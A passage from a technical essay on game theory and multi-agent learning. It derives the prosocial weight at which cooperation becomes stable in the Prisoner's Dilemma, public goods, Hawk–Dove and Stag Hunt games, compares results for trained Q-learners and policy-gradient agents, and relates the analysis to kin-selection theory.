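The value of defecting, 5 − 10λ, falls steadily as λ rises, but behaviour changes abruptly at λ = 0.5. An agent gains a tenth of a point by defecting at λ = 0.49 and loses a tenth of a point by defecting at λ = 0.51. An agent that always takes the better of two actions responds only to the sign of this value, so it switches from always defecting to always cooperating. When two such agents play each other, their payoffs in the game jump from 5 each to 10 each. The jump occurs because the agents must choose between separate actions. When an agent can take slightly more or slightly less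 from a shared stock, its behaviour can change gradually.

In the conventional letters, defecting against a cooperator gains T − R and costs the other player R − S. The lowest λ at which mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, the *equilibrium threshold*, is therefore

$$\frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

One condition for a social dilemma, 2R > T + S, rearranges to T − R < R − S, so the threshold must be below 1.

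The punishment P doesn't appear in this formula. If mutual defection gave each player 1 instead of 5, the players would lose far more by failing to cooperate, but mutual cooperation would still need a λ of 1/2. More generally, Apt and Schäfer compare the weight a game requires with its *price of stability*, the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the best Nash equilibrium. They prove that for any positive weight and any price of stability above 1, they can construct a game that has both. So we can't determine how much weight a group needs to put on others from how badly it does when selfish alone.

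Under this rule, an agent with any λ below 1 will also commit a theft that merely moves payoff from one agent to another, because such an act has g = ℓ and a ratio of 1. Agents that weigh the sum refrain from stealing only if the theft also destroys something or the victim needed the goods more than the thief did. In the survival game, the blow destroys the victim's health.

### A private preference against a shared reward

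Ivanov and colleagues describe the threshold they found in the survival game as consistent with an earlier analysis by Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. That analysis concerns a team whose members share a task but have different tastes about how to do it. The musicians in an ensemble, for instance, all want to please the audience, but each has a preferred way of playing. Agent *k* learns from

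$$\alpha_k R_e + (1-\alpha_k) R_k$$

where $R_e$ is the reward that the whole team shares, $R_k$ is the agent's private preference, and $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the shared reward. (This is not the α in Apt and Schäfer's formula.)

The argument rests on these premises:

- Two agents, A and B, each choose one of two actions, once.
- If A plays action *i* and B plays action *j*, A's private payoff is $a_{ij}$ and B's is $b_{ij}$.
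- Both also receive the same shared reward, $e_{ij}$.
- The highest shared reward is $e_{11}$. The numbering of the actions is arbitrary, so this rules nothing out.

The question is when both agents will stick to action 1, which is best for the team. If B plays action 1, A strictly prefers to do the same when

$$(1-\alpha_A)\,a_{11} + \alpha_A\, e_{11} \;>\; (1-\alpha_A)\,a_{21} + \alpha_A\, e_{21}$$

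Durugkar and colleagues write δ(a) = $a_{21} - a_{11}$ for what A privately gains by switching to action 2, and δ(e) = $e_{21} - e_{11}$ for the resulting change in the shared reward. The second quantity is never positive, because $e_{11}$ is the highest shared reward. Collecting the terms in $\alpha_A$ gives

$$\alpha_A > \frac{\delta(a)}{\delta(a) - \delta(e)}$$

The threshold is A's temptation divided by the sum of that temptation and the team's loss. Suppose a violinist would enjoy a faster tempo 2 points more, but the audience would enjoy the performance 6 points less. The violinist keeps to the agreed tempo if α is above 2/(2 + 6), or one quarter.

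B has an inequality of the same form, with its own temptation $b_{12} - b_{11}$ and the team's loss from its own switch. Neither agent's weight appears in the other's inequality, so each agent's weight has to exceed its own threshold, whatever the other's weight is. With more agents or more actions, there is one inequality for each agent and each action it could switch to, with everyone else's action held fixed. An agent's weight then has to exceed the largest of its thresholds.

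In this setup the private preference need have nothing to do with the shared reward. Ivanov and colleagues' blend is the special case in which the private payoffs are the players' own payoffs and the shared reward is their sum. A selfish act then has δ(a) = g. It changes the sum by the agent's gain minus the others' loss, so δ(e) = g − ℓ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\delta(a) - \delta(e) = g - (g - \ell) = \ell$$

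and the inequality becomes α > g/ℓ, with α in the role of λ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, δ(a) is 5 and δ(e) is 15 − 20 = −5, which again gives 5/10.

Durugkar and colleagues wanted to show that a team can reach its best outcome even when its members keep some weight on their own preferences. A threshold below 1 is enough to show this.

### Many players and many temptations

Apt and Schäfer work out the same rule for any number of players and strategies. They start from a *social optimum*, an outcome with the highest possible sum of payoffs, and look at every way in which a single player could profit by leaving it. The *appeal factor* of such a deviation is the player's gain divided by the resulting loss of social welfare. The group loses what the others lose minus what the deviator gains, so the appeal factor is

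$$\frac{g}{\ell - g}$$

When α times social welfare is added to every payoff, a deviation no longer benefits the agent once α reaches the deviation's appeal factor, g/(ℓ − g). Here g is the agent's gain in its original payoff and ℓ is the total loss to the others. Substituting this value of α into λ = α/(1+α) gives the equivalent threshold for λ, which is g/ℓ.

The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium. For a given optimum, the α required is the largest appeal factor of any profitable deviation, because the weight has to overcome the strongest temptation. If there are several optima, the selfishness level is the smallest of these values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting from mutual cooperation gains the defector 5 and lowers the group's total reward by 5, so the selfishness level is 1, which corresponds to λ = 1/2. Apt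 and Schäfer also prove that if one value of α is enough, every larger value is too.

The method excludes any optimum from which a player could gain by moving to another optimum. Such a move leaves the group's welfare unchanged, so adding any multiple of that welfare to the player's reward would not remove the incentive to move.

Two of their examples show how group size affects the threshold. In their Prisoner's Dilemma for *n* players, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives *b* to each of the others. A defector saves *c* and deprives the others of b(n−1) in total, so the selfishness level of c/(b(n−1) − c) becomes

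$$\lambda = \frac{c}{b(n-1)}$$

The two-player table used so far has c = 5 and b = 10, with 5 added to every payoff.

In the public goods game, each player decides how much of a budget to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by *m*, which is greater than 1, and divides it equally among all *n* players, whatever they put in. A player who withholds one unit keeps it but loses a share m/n of the return, for a gain of 1 − m/n. Each of the others also loses m/n. The selfishness level is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), or

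$$\lambda = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

The table gives the threshold λ in both games.

| Players | Prisoner's Dilemma, b = 10, c = 5 | Public goods game, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The two games need the same weight with three players, but different weights in larger groups. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator benefits every other player by the full 10 points, so each new player adds to the harm a defector does. In the public goods game, the same return is split among more people, so the total harm of withholding a unit hardly changes, while the contributor gets back a smaller share of the return. The threshold therefore rises towards 1/m, which is one half here. For a blow that injures a single victim, adding bystanders changes neither the gain nor the harm, so the ratio between them should stay the same.

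Harm can also come from leaving a shared arrangement. Suppose two firms split the cost of a warehouse that costs 10, and one of them could move to a smaller warehouse that costs 2. Moving would save that firm 3 but leave the other to pay 5 more, so the ratio of gain to harm is 3/5. Apt and Schäfer show that when each player picks one facility and its users share the cost, the threshold for λ is at most 1 − 2/*r* for any number of players, where *r* is the cost of the most expensive facility divided by that of the cheapest and is greater than 2. Here *r* is 5, so the bound is also 3/5.

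When a player has many ways to be selfish, the smallest may be the hardest to prevent. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, each player receives that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays an equal penalty. The total is greatest when both claim 100. If the bonus is 10 and one player drops to 95, that player gains 5 and the other loses 15, a ratio of 1/3. If the player drops only to 99, the player gains 9 and the other loses 11, a ratio of about 0.82. At λ = 0.5, the player would therefore undercut by 1 but not by 5.

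### Games with no threshold below 1

If players can deviate by as little as they like, there may be no sufficient weight below 1. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player chooses what fraction of a resource to take and earns that fraction multiplied by the fraction left untouched. Their total earnings are highest when they take half the resource between them.

When two players each take a quarter of the resource, each earns 1/8. If one takes an extra amount ε, it gains ε/4 − ε² and the other loses ε/4, so the gain-to-harm ratio is 1 − 4ε. The ratio is 0.96 for an extra hundredth of the resource and 0.996 for an extra thousandth. Because it approaches 1 as ε shrinks, some small extra amount is worth taking for any λ below 1. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium only at λ = 1, which corresponds to an infinite selfishness level.

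Apt and Schäfer's measure is also infinite in Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Social welfare there counts the firms' profits but not their customers' welfare, so the "cooperative" outcome is a cartel that holds back supply. The measure is infinite in Bertrand competition too, where two firms set prices and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. If both charge the same price, either firm can take the other's half of the profit by charging slightly less, which barely reduces the total.

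In the commons and in Cournot competition, the selfishness level is infinite because it is defined by the exact optimum, but equilibria can still come close to that optimum. In the two-player commons at λ = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which each player takes 2/7 instead of the optimal 1/4, and together they earn 98 per cent of the best possible total. Each player's equilibrium share falls gradually from 1/3 at λ = 0 to 1/4 at λ = 1, so there is no point at which cooperation suddenly becomes stable.

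Bertrand competition is harsher, because for any λ below 1 the only equilibrium is for both firms to sell at cost and earn nothing. Suppose both firms charge the same price above cost, and call their joint profit 1. A firm that keeps to this price has a blended payoff of (1+λ)/2, while one that undercuts slightly gets nearly 1, which is more. Behaviour can jump only at λ = 1, where each firm weights the other's profit as much as its own and sharing the largest possible profit also becomes an equilibrium.

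### A dilemma in which one player can sacrifice

Ivanov and colleagues also trained agents on a one-shot game small enough to check by hand. It is the same Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the column player has a third action, Sacrifice.

| | Column defects | Column cooperates | Column sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row defects | 5, 5 | 15, 0 | 21, 0 |
| Row cooperates | 0, 15 | 10, 10 | 21, 0 |

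When the column player sacrifices, it gets nothing and the row player gets 21, whatever the row player does. That total is one point more than mutual cooperation produces, so a column player that cares only about the total will give up its own 10 points to gain one more point for the group.

The two players were tabular Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Ivanov and colleagues trained them for 100,000 rounds at each λ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. After each round, the estimate for the chosen action moved a tenth of the way towards the payoff received. The agents began by choosing entirely at random, and the chance of a random move fell to zero during training. Up to λ = 0.3 both defected, and from 0.4 to 0.8 both cooperated. From 0.9 the row player still cooperated and the column player sacrificed.

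The gain-to-harm rule makes predictions that can be compared with these results. The thresholds below are calculated from the payoff table; Ivanov and colleagues do not report them.

- Against a defector, the column player's best alternative to defecting is to sacrifice. Defecting gains it 5 and costs the row player 16. Mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium at λ = 5/16, or about 0.31.
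- Against a cooperator, defecting instead of cooperating gains either player 5 and costs the other 10, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at λ = 1/2.
- Against a cooperator, cooperating instead of sacrificing gains the column player 10 and costs the row player 11. Above λ = 10/11, or about 0.91, the column player prefers to sacrifice.

Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium at such a low λ because of the option to sacrifice. Without that option, mutual defection would remain an equilibrium up to λ = 1/2. The row player is indifferent between its two actions when the column player sacrifices, so it is also an equilibrium from λ = 5/16 upwards for the row player to defect and the column player to sacrifice. The full comparison for pure strategies is as follows, with the row player's action first.

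| λ | Equilibria | What the Q-learners did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Defect–Defect | Defect–Defect |
| 0.4 | Defect–Sacrifice | Cooperate–Cooperate |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Cooperate–Cooperate, Defect–Sacrifice | Cooperate–Cooperate |
| 0.9 | Cooperate–Cooperate, Defect–Sacrifice | Cooperate–Sacrifice |
| 1 | Cooperate–Sacrifice, Defect–Sacrifice | Cooperate–Sacrifice |

(At exactly 0.5 the players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator, and the tie adds Cooperate–Defect to the list.)

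The learners abandoned mutual defection between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, as predicted, but this is only a rough test because the weights were 0.1 apart. They ended in an equilibrium at nine of the eleven weights. The exceptions were λ = 0.4, where they cooperated too early, and λ = 0.9, where the column player sacrificed too early.

At λ = 0.9 the error is tiny, and the random moves probably account for it. Sacrificing is worth 18.9 to the column player whatever the row player does. Cooperating is worth 19 if the row player cooperates but only 13.5 if it defects, so cooperating is better only if the row player defects less than about 2 per cent of the time. Because of its random moves, the row player would have defected more often than that for most of the training. By the time those moves had nearly stopped, the column player had few chances left to revise its estimates.

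The result at λ = 0.4 needs a different explanation. Defecting there earns a player one point more than cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (15 to 14) or defects (7 to 6), so the partner's random moves can't have made cooperation the better choice. The learners may instead have relied on outdated estimates. If a player last tried defecting while its partner was also defecting, it will have recorded a value of about 7 for defection. Mutual cooperation gives 14, so the player keeps cooperating, although defecting would now earn 15. As the random moves die out, the player stops trying defection, which would correct its estimate. This is a conjecture, because how the agents arrived at their actions, and whether they would do so again, can't be inferred from one pair of actions for each weight.

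The game also shows a weakness in defining success by the players' total payoff. By Apt and Schäfer's measure, the game's threshold is 5/16 rather than 1/2, because at 5/16 an outcome with the highest total, 21, becomes an equilibrium. In that outcome the row player defects and gets all 21 while the column player gets nothing, which few people would call cooperation.

### Other equilibria, longer games and unknown payoffs

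The rule gives the condition under which nobody gains by abandoning cooperation, but it doesn't guarantee that the players will cooperate in the first place. Durugkar and colleagues note that other equilibria may exist. In a simple example from Apt and Schäfer, two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The selfishness level is 0, since choosing A together is already an equilibrium for selfish players. But choosing B together is also an equilibrium at every λ up to and including 1, because a player who switches alone still earns nothing. Apt and Schäfer therefore require only that *some* equilibrium be optimal. If they required it of every equilibrium, the selfishness level would often be infinite.

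Xu and colleagues define a nearly identical measure directly on the λ scale and call it the *altruism level*. It is zero for the Stag Hunt, a dilemma with fear but no greed, yet selfish players in that game have an equilibrium at mutual defection as well as at mutual cooperation. A threshold of zero therefore doesn't mean that selfish agents will cooperate.

The equilibrium players reach can depend on what they expect of each other. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma used here, expectations don't matter, because defecting raises a player's own reward by 5 and lowers the other's by 10 whatever the other does. In most games, the gain and the harm vary with the other player's action. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) examines players who know how much they care about the other but not how much the other cares about them. If fear is stronger than greed, cooperating becomes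 more attractive the more a player expects the other to cooperate. A cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can then both exist under the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruism is distributed, so knowing every player's λ isn't enough to predict what they will do.

The analysis also covers only a single step. Durugkar and colleagues say it extends easily to a repeated game if the same conditions hold at each step, but in the survival game each action changes the conditions for later steps. An injured agent is weaker on the next turn, and an agent that has just lost its food may have to fight for more. The gain and the harm therefore have to be measured as differences in long-run returns, which depend on how every agent behaves afterwards. If the victim hits back, for example, the attacker gains less and the threshold is lower. It can fall to zero between players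 who use tit-for-tat. The ratio can also change between turns. A unit of stolen food is presumably worth more to a starving attacker than to a well-fed one, so the same agent at the same λ might rob its neighbour on one turn and leave it alone on another.

Finally, the players in the derivation know their payoffs. Durugkar and colleagues don't assume that learning will reach an equilibrium, and they claim one only if agents correctly predict both their private and their shared returns. A learner has to estimate *g* and *ℓ* from experience, and it acts on those estimates. If it judges the harm of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma to be 8 instead of 10, it will keep defecting until λ reaches 0.625, whereas an estimate of 12 will make it stop at about 0.42.

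Errors about the harm are probably more common than errors about the gain. An agent sees its own payoff change soon after it acts, but the others' payoffs also depend on everything the others do. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much one agent's action contributed to a reward that depends on many agents. Ivanov and colleagues point out that blending the rewards does nothing to solve it. An agent that receives the blend as a single number has to separate the effect of its own action from the effects of the others' actions, which is likely to be harder with more agents.

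## When cooperation fails at one point, over a range, or gradually

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a single weight, λ = 1/2, separates cooperation from defection, because the gain and the harm from defecting don't depend on the other player's move. In most games they do depend on it, so an agent may need one weight to cooperate with a cooperator and a different weight to cooperate with a defector. How cooperation breaks down as λ falls depends on which weight is larger.

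### Greed and fear have separate thresholds

When both players have prosociality coefficient λ, the row player's blended payoffs in any two-player dilemma are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R + λR | S + λT |
| Defect | T + λS | P + λP |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if R + λR > T + λS, which gives the equilibrium threshold from the previous section:

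$$\lambda > \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

Against a defector, cooperating is better if S + λT > P + λP. As long as T is greater than P, this gives

$$\lambda > \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

The numerators are the two temptations from the first section, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), so we can call the two weights the *greed threshold* and the *fear threshold*.

In both fractions, the numerator and denominator add up to T − S, so the stronger temptation always has the higher threshold. The thresholds are equal only when greed and fear are equal. Here are three games, one for each possibility.

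| T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Greed threshold | Fear threshold | Equilibria between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (no gap) |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | one cooperates, the other defects |

All three games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and selfish players defect in each. Players' behaviour differs between the games only when they put some weight on each other's payoff. In the first game, they switch between defecting and cooperating at a single value of that weight.

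### Stronger fear: the outcome depends on where the agents start

In the second game at λ = 0.5, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 4.5 and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. The same holds for every λ between 1/3 and 1.

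*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes a simple learning process for games of this kind. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate, picks the better action given that belief, and then adjusts the belief toward what the partner did. If both agents start above the critical belief, where cooperating becomes the better action, each sees the other cooperate and becomes more confident. If both start below it, each sees the other defect and becomes less confident. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each learns.

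In the second game, the critical belief works out at 2(1−λ)/(1+λ):

| λ | Belief in the partner's cooperation needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 0% |

Throughout this range, a higher weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the agents reach cooperation, called that equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite work in evolutionary game theory in which large populations with rare mutations settle on whichever equilibrium has the larger basin. By that standard, agents should settle on cooperation above λ = 0.6, well above the weight at which it first becomes an equilibrium.

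The threshold a designer measures can depend on whether they lower or raise λ during training. Suppose a designer trains agents at λ = 1 until they cooperate, then lowers λ a little at a time and keeps training. If the agents make few random moves, they should go on cooperating until λ drops below 1/3. If the designer instead starts with selfish agents and raises λ in the same game, the agents might keep defecting until λ is nearly 1.

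### Stronger greed: one agent gives way to the other

In the third game at λ = 0.5, against a cooperator, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 4.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. Each player now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in equilibrium one cooperates and the other defects.

Cooperation here fails in two steps. Above λ = 2/3, both players cooperate and earn a total of 6. Below 2/3, one of them defects and the total drops to 5, all of which goes to the defector. The cooperator could earn 1 by defecting too, but that would reduce the other player's reward by 4, so it keeps cooperating until λ falls below 1/4. Below 1/4, both defect and earn a total of 2.

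Two identical agents have no obvious way to decide which one gives way. If they can't settle into roles, there is still a symmetric equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability (4λ−1)/(1+λ). This probability is 0 at λ = 1/4, 2/3 at λ = 1/2, and 1 at λ = 2/3. The same payoffs can therefore produce two sudden drops in cooperation if the agents settle into roles, or one smooth decline if they don't.

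### The Hawk–Dove contest

Biologists use the Hawk–Dove game to study how animals compete for food, mates or territory. Two animals want a prize worth V. A Hawk is prepared to fight for it, while a Dove backs down from a Hawk. In *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012), a Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves each have an even chance of getting it without a fight. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize and an even chance of an injury that lowers its payoff by C.

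Compare Hawk with Dove for an agent with weight λ. Whatever the opponent does, playing Hawk raises the agent's expected share of the prize by V/2 and lowers the opponent's by the same amount. This transfer is worth (1−λ)V/2 to the agent. If the opponent is also a Hawk, which happens with some probability *h*, the two fight and each loses C/2 on average. The agent counts its own loss in full and the opponent's at λ, so the fight costs it (1+λ)C/2. The advantage of playing Hawk is therefore

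$$(1-\lambda)\frac{V}{2} \;-\; h\,(1+\lambda)\frac{C}{2}$$

The more often others play Hawk, the less it pays. The two actions are equally good when

$$h = \frac{V(1-\lambda)}{C(1+\lambda)}$$

If this exceeds 1, Hawk is better even against an opponent who is certain to play Hawk, so everyone always plays it. With V = 6 and C = 4, the formula gives the following.

| λ | Chance that an agent plays Hawk | Chance that a meeting leads to a fight | Total payoff per meeting |
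|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Some fighting occurs at every λ below 1, because taking the prize from a Dove is a pure transfer, with a gain-to-harm ratio of 1. The greed threshold is therefore 1, while the fear threshold is 0.2. Any reported weight at which fighting begins depends on how much fighting the experimenter requires. It is λ = 0.65 if one meeting in ten must end in a fight, and 0.36 if half must.

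That smooth curve applies when the agents randomise independently. If they can tell each other apart and learn that one of them always takes the prize, they never fight while λ is between 0.2 and 1, and fighting starts all at once when λ falls to 0.2.

### Hawks, Doves and relatives

Biologists reached a similar formula by asking how relatives should treat each other. William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection leads an animal to act as though it valued a relative's survival at a fraction *r* of its own. The fraction measures how closely the two are related and is 1/2 for full siblings. Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, writes the resulting payoff, called *inclusive fitness*, as one's own payoff plus *r* times the relative's. This is the blend used here with *r* in place of λ, so it gives the same Hawk–Dove formula. For V = 6 and C = 4, full siblings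 should play Hawk half the time.

John Maynard Smith conjectured that one could use inclusive fitness in this way for games in general. Alan Grafen objected in 1979 that relatives also tend to inherit the same behaviour, so an animal is more likely to face its own strategy than it would be among strangers. His alternative, which Hines and Maynard Smith adopted the same year under the name *personal fitness*, leaves the relative's payoff out altogether. If π(x, y) is the payoff of playing x against y, the measures are:

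- Inclusive fitness: π(x, y) + r·π(y, x)
- Personal fitness: r·π(x, x) + (1−r)·π(x, y)

According to Bergstrom's two maxims, under inclusive fitness an animal should care about its relative's payoff, whereas under personal fitness it should act as though, with probability *r*, the relative would copy whatever it does.

In some games the choice of measure makes no difference. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, whatever the partner does. By either measure, helping is better when rb > c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, b = 10 and c = 5, so helping becomes better once r exceeds 1/2, which is also the threshold for λ.

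The Hawk–Dove game is different. Suppose each animal is born either a Hawk or a Dove. With probability *r* it meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Setting the average payoffs of the two types equal gives the share of Hawks as

$$h = \frac{V}{C} - \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Baker and colleagues get the same expression for the share of Hawks in a population that also contains "eavesdroppers", which fight only opponents that lost their last contest. The two formulas give quite different results for V = 6 and C = 4.

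| r | Inclusive fitness | Personal fitness, animals born as one type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0 |

The match at 0.5 is a coincidence of these numbers. Under personal fitness, Hawks disappear at r = 0.6, because a Hawk's close relatives are so often Hawks that Hawks mostly injure each other.

If each animal instead inherits a *probability* of playing Hawk, personal fitness also gives V(1−r)/(C(1+r)), so inclusive fitness, in Grafen's words as Bergstrom quotes them, "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". The two measures agree here because they differ only in the effect of both relatives changing their behaviour together. This effect is proportional to the square of the change in probability, so it is negligible when a mutation changes the probability slightly, but not when a mutation turns a Dove into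 a Hawk.

*Kin selection and frequency dependence* treats this joint effect as a *synergistic effect*, separate from kin selection. A synergistic effect arises when an act's consequences depend on whether the other individual does the same. For two players it equals R + P − T − S, which is fear minus greed. It is zero in the games where behaviour flips at one point and inclusive and personal fitness agree.

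The correspondence for probabilities also has limits. Hines and Maynard Smith showed that an equilibrium under personal fitness in which animals mix their actions is also an equilibrium under inclusive fitness, but the converse can fail. For traits that vary continuously, such as how much an animal grows or eats, *Unifying genetic and game theoretic models of kin selection for continuous traits* (1998) finds no simple correspondence in general. Which measure of fitness works can also depend on the genetics. Bergstrom considers siblings whose behavior depends on whether they are the older or the younger. Inclusive fitness correctly identifies the stable populations if separate, unlinked genes control the two roles, while a version of personal fitness does so if one gene controls both.

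When agents are trained on a blended reward, the designer sets the weight on the other's payoff, so that weight isn't in dispute. The biologists were arguing about whether evolution produces animals that behave as if they had such a reward. The inclusive-fitness formula therefore holds for two trained agents that each learn the best response to the other, provided they can mix strategies. Personal fitness might be the better guide if a designer copied successful policies and let the copies meet each other more often than they would by chance.

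### A stable outcome or a dominant choice

There are two reasonable criteria for a high enough weight. Apt and Schäfer require only that some outcome with the highest total payoff be a Nash equilibrium. Willis and colleagues use the stricter criterion that cooperating be a dominant strategy. The lowest λ that meets this criterion is the *dominance threshold*, and in a two-player dilemma it is the larger of the greed and fear thresholds.

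Willis and colleagues express it as the *symmetrical self-interest level*, s*, the largest share of their rewards that players can keep under reward exchange while cooperation is still dominant. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 and cooperating gives the other player 3. They find that s* = 3/4, which converts to λ = 1/3. The table lists both thresholds for their three standard games.

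| Game | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium threshold | Dominance threshold | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The criteria differ only for the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria for selfish players. The gap between their thresholds is wider in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, where the equilibrium threshold is 1/3 and the dominance threshold is 1.

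Willis and colleagues prefer dominance because an equilibrium depends too much on what the players expect of each other. If several outcomes are optimal, the players may aim for different ones. Even if only one is optimal, a player who doubts that the others will aim for it may not do so either. But dominance can require more than a player will accept. In Chicken, for example, a player who is sure the other will cooperate expects to earn 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign a contract that would leave it with 3.

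In some games, no common weight makes cooperation dominant. Willis and colleagues construct one with three players in which the total is 7 if exactly two cooperate and 6 if all three do. Above λ = 1/3, each of the three outcomes with a single defector is an equilibrium. All of the players are in the same position, however, so giving them all the same weight can't determine who should defect. (Under the definition that Willis and colleagues use, this game isn't a social dilemma, since cooperating sometimes lowers the total. For every game that does qualify, the dominance threshold is at most 1.)

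The standard games can also be extended to larger groups, where the difficulty of cooperation depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, s* is 3/(n+2) for *n* players, so three players can keep 60 per cent of their rewards, ten can keep 25 per cent and a hundred can keep only 3 per cent. But all these shares convert to λ = 1/3, because a cooperator still gives up 1 point to provide 3, however many others there are. The share falls because each player has to spread its transfers over more players to give each of them the same stake. Chicken and the Stag Hunt also stay at a constant λ, which is 1/2 for any number of players.

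For a given base game, the threshold s* is also the same in all four arrangements that Willis and colleagues try: a ring in which each player's action affects one neighbour, a group in which everyone affects everyone equally, a circle in which the effect fades with distance, and a group in which a single "tycoon" plays against each of the others. This is because the arrangement changes who is harmed but not the ratio of gain to total harm. Players on the ring could keep 75 per cent of their own reward at any group size if each shared the rest only with the neighbour whose action affects it.

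### Learning agents in the Stag Hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer provide early evidence that learners with a prosocial reward more often reach the better of two equilibria. In their Stag Hunt, two agents who hunt together get 2 each, and an agent who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. An agent who hunts alone gets a lower payoff *g*, which the experimenters varied.

Joint hunting is an equilibrium even for selfish agents, so the equilibrium threshold is 0. There is no dominance threshold, because an agent who hunts while the other forages hurts itself and does the other no good. No weight on the other's payoff, however large, makes that worthwhile. Prosociality can therefore help only by changing the critical belief, which for these payoffs is

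$$\frac{1-g}{(2-g)(1+\lambda)}$$

If a lone hunter loses 2 points, a selfish agent hunts only when it thinks its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. At λ = 1, the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent. Two agents who know nothing about each other's plans, and so assume a 50 per cent chance of hunting, would forage if selfish and hunt if prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove more generally that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player's weight increases.

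They then trained pairs of agents with a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the probability of each action to raise the expected reward. Selfish pairs often ended up foraging when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. A prosocial agent is quicker to hunt, and its partner then learns from experience that hunting is worthwhile. The experiments tested only selfish agents and agents at λ = 1, so they don't show how much prosociality an agent needs.

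With five agents, the effect depended on which agents played each other. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a "weak-link" game, where each agent chooses how much effort to put in and the lowest effort determines everyone's result. The group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. An agent that alone raises its effort lowers its own reward and benefits nobody, so again no weight can remove the bad equilibria.

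The same approach carried over to games on a five-by-five grid, where agents saw only raw pixels and had to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. In one game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent was enough to help, because even agents moving at random sometimes picked a mature plant, and once one agent waited, the other easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference because the stag chased the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent usually met the stag alone, so it learned to keep away.

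Two other games produced gradual changes even though the agents had no need to randomise. In *Escalation*, the agents earn a point each time they step together onto a marked square, and if one stops, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. A version based on the video game Pong works similarly. Average payoffs in both games varied smoothly with the size of the penalty and the agents' prosociality. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to the many possible joint policies, each of which keeps the streak going a little longer than the last, with slightly more reward and risk. Each extra step presumably has its own critical belief, so a small fall in λ would shorten the streak without ending cooperation.

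## The Eldorado experiment: the weight at which agents begin to fight

An attack moves something from the victim to the attacker and usually destroys something as well. Call the amount that changes hands *t* and the amount destroyed *d*. The attacker gains t and the victim loses t + d, so the gain-to-harm ratio is

$$\frac{t}{t+d}$$

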